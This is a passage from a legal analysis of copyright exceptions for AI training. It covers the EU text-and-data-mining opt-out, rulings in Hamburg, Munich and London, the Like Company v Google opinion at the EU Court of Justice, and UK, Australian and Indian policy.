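The European Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception, and lawmakers added Article 4 during the negotiations. The preamble mentions government services, business decisions and new technologies as purposes of mining, but not programs that write or draw. Most of the public argument was about uploads to platforms such as YouTube.

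Lawmakers had seen ChatGPT by the time they adopted the AI Act in 2024, and they deliberately built on a rule written for earlier machines. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy to "identify and respect" the reservations that copyright owners make under Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, as REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports. Developers promise to do this partly by obeying robots.txt. Scholars still disagree about whether the older rule fits AI. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that generative uses fail the three-step test, an international standard that limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper that Google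 funded, argues that training is not reproduction at all, and that Article 4 would cover it even if it were.

### A photographer's objection in Hamburg

The first important test of the opt-out was the photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset of 5.85 billion image links. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website to check that the caption matched. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs.

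In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which applies even if the owner objects. The judges added that an objection written in ordinary language might well be machine-readable, since AI can now understand it. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court also ruled for LAION, relying on both the research exception and the commercial one. It held that Kneschke's objection did not count because he had not shown that the technology of 2021 could read it.

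On this reasoning, the same written refusal could fail in 2021 and work in 2026. As language models improve, it becomes harder for a developer to claim that its crawler could not understand it. But an owner would have to prove what software could do on the day of the copying, which would be difficult for a photographer.

LAION's defense under the research exception does less than it may seem to help companies get around the rules for commercial use. Stability AI built a commercial product with LAION's dataset, but a company that uses LAION's links has to download the pictures itself and respect the owners' reservations. The case would be harder if a research group handed over the pictures themselves.

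### Songs and photographs inside a model

In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. One was the Munich Regional Court, where GEMA, the German music rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT wrote out almost word for word when given simple prompts. The court ruled on November 11 that the model contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. It accepted that Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive can cover the copies a developer makes to prepare and analyze a dataset. But it held that memorized lyrics fall outside Article 4, because the model has kept the lyrics themselves as well as information about them.

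The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the answers. OpenAI had blamed its users for asking, but the judges reasoned that the company had chosen the training data and trained the models, and that the users' requests were too simple to have shaped the result. No American court had settled whether a chatbot's maker or its user is responsible for copied text in its answers. OpenAI appealed, and the case may reach the EU Court of Justice, according to The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026).

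A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Getty Images' suit against Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into Britain. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that intangible things such as software can be infringing copies, but rejected the claim because the model's weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over generated pictures that carried versions of its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

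The Munich and London courts reached seemingly contradictory rulings on different evidence. In Munich, the model produced lyrics that the request had not supplied, so it must have contained them in some form. In London, Getty did not try to show that the weights held particular photographs. Together the decisions suggest that a model can hold copies of some works and not others, which matches research on memorization. That makes it hard to classify a whole model as either a copy or not a copy.

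### Dolphins at Lake Balaton

The EU Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI from Hungary, where Like Company runs news websites. In July 2023 one of the sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot for a summary of the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, says the answer mentioned a pool measuring 25 by 15 meters and critics' fears for the environment, neither of which was in the article.

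Like Company sued under a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training on such articles infringes that right, and whether the chatbot's answers do. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but are not bound by them, and they have yet to rule.

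Advocate General Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of the Court of Justice of the EU's press release. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of them. He still said that Article 4 generally permits training, though *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) warns that some of his remarks on hypothetical matters are provisional. Cornelißen (2026), in the German commentary *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar would not let developers take works from obvious pirate sites or break technical protections. Owners could object through robots.txt, Google-Extended, or even their terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand those terms. This is more generous to owners than the Hamburg appeals court was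 to Kneschke, although the test is similar.

Szpunar gave more attention to chatbot answers. The publishers' right protects an article's expression but not the facts it reports. He thinks a chatbot that fetches an article can infringe this right by accessing the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or by giving an answer that follows the article's expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin answer probably did not infringe in either way.

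Szpunar rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly agrees to let chatbots reuse them. In *Field*, Judge Jones had inferred that kind of consent from a missing tag. The EU legislature did choose to treat an owner's silence as permission for data mining, but Szpunar was unwilling to extend that permission to chatbots' answers.

The chatbot's provider would be liable if infringing answers are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent them. This test would be stricter than *Cox* for a company that does nothing to prevent infringement.

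The opinion's weak point is its economics. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers who can refuse will be able to bargain, and he says no competition authority has found this. Publishers' weak position over AI Overviews supports his point.

In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) asked the Court of Justice to be cautious. The Budapest Court of Appeal had already treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. If the Court of Justice adopts the same definition, one exception could govern nearly all automated reading in Europe, from search engines to chatbots, and a publisher that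 wanted to refuse one but not the other would have to word its refusal carefully.

### Training in another country

Copyright law is territorial, so a country's courts generally apply its law only to copying that happens there. A strict training rule therefore may not apply to a company that trains its models abroad. Getty Images, for example, sued Stability AI in Britain for copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

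The EU tried to close this gap in Recital 106 of the AI Act's preamble, which states that anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with European copyright rules, wherever the training happened, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. The Next Web notes that this concern mirrors the US Justice Department's complaint that licensing costs would help foreign rivals. Winning its court case in Manhattan would not release OpenAI from the European duty.

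Suppose a photographer in Lyon puts a reservation on her website, and an American company ignores it. It copies her pictures and trains its model in Ohio, then sells the service in France. She probably has no French claim over the copying in Ohio. The Commission could ask whether the company's policy respects reservations, but she would get no money from that. Recitals help interpret a law but create no duties by themselves. However, if the finished model has memorized her pictures and a court follows the Munich ruling, the company may be making or distributing copies in France. So when training happens abroad, whether the model contains copies may matter more than the training exceptions.

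Industry supporters worry that strict countries will lose AI development altogether. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, warns that such countries give up the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Biga defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise but concedes that an unrestricted exception might bring larger economic gains. It is hard to test whether strict rules drive development away. Japan has had one of the most permissive laws since 2019, yet OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta built their best-known models mainly in the United States, where the law was unsettled. Chips, money and staff seem to have mattered more than copyright law. It is more plausible that a company choosing between two data centers would prefer the one where its copying is clearly lawful.

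### Britain, Australia and India

Britain nearly became as permissive as Singapore. It already allowed text and data mining for noncommercial research, and in June 2022 its government announced plans to allow it for any purpose, with no opt-out for copyright holders. Artists and publishers objected, ChatGPT appeared in November, and by February 2023 ministers had dropped the plan.

In December 2024 Britain's new government opened a consultation and said it preferred a version of the European rule, with an opt-out for rights holders and a duty to disclose training data. More than a thousand musicians protested with an album of recordings of empty studios, and the House of Lords held up a data bill for weeks to demand disclosure. Of the people who answered through the government's online form, 88 percent wanted developers to need a license in every case, and only 3 percent backed the government's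 preference. Respondents chose to take part and most had a stake, so these figures measure organized opposition better than public opinion. The opposition still worked, and in a March 2026 report the government no longer named the opt-out as its preferred option and proposed no other exception in its place.

Australia has no general fair use defense, so training AI there on copyrighted work without a license is risky. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, asked whether the country should adopt a copyright exception for text and data mining. Michelle Rowland, the attorney general, ruled it out that October and asked a group of industry and creative representatives to look at paid licensing instead.

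In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory license that would let developers train on any work they can lawfully access. Copyright owners could not refuse. Developers that make money from their AI systems would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a mining exception. The proposal resembles two American compromises, the 1909 compulsory license for piano rolls and the 1992 levy on digital audio recorders. It would also remove the cost of finding owners, which has been the main argument against opt-in.

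The likely difficulty is that the payments would be small. If a developer earned $200 million, the rate were 1 percent, and 2 million owners had works in the training data, each owner would receive $1 on average, before the collecting body's costs. A higher rate would help, but large models are trained on so many works that no plausible rate would pay most owners much.

The three laws and the Indian proposal compare as follows:

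| | Japan (2018) | EU, Article 4 (2019) | Singapore (2021) | India (proposed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial training** | Allowed, unless people are also meant to enjoy the work | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Owner's right to refuse** | None in general | Yes, by a machine-readable reservation | None | None |
| **Access to the works** | No express condition | Must be lawful | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
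| **Payment for training** | None | None, unless the owner refuses and then sells a license | None | Share of revenue |

Timing seems to explain more of these differences than careful drafting does. In 2021 Singapore passed nearly the same rule that Britain announced in 2022 and then had to abandon. Few authors had reason to oppose an exception for data analysis before ChatGPT, but they organized quickly afterward. The early laws are therefore not evidence that their countries weighed authors' interests against those of chatbot developers and chose the developers.

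The early laws are also hard to undo. The AI Act, the policies its Article 53 requires, and developers' promises about robots.txt all now depend on Article 4 of the directive. Article 30 gives Europe a chance to reconsider by requiring the Commission to review the directive, no sooner than June 7, 2026.
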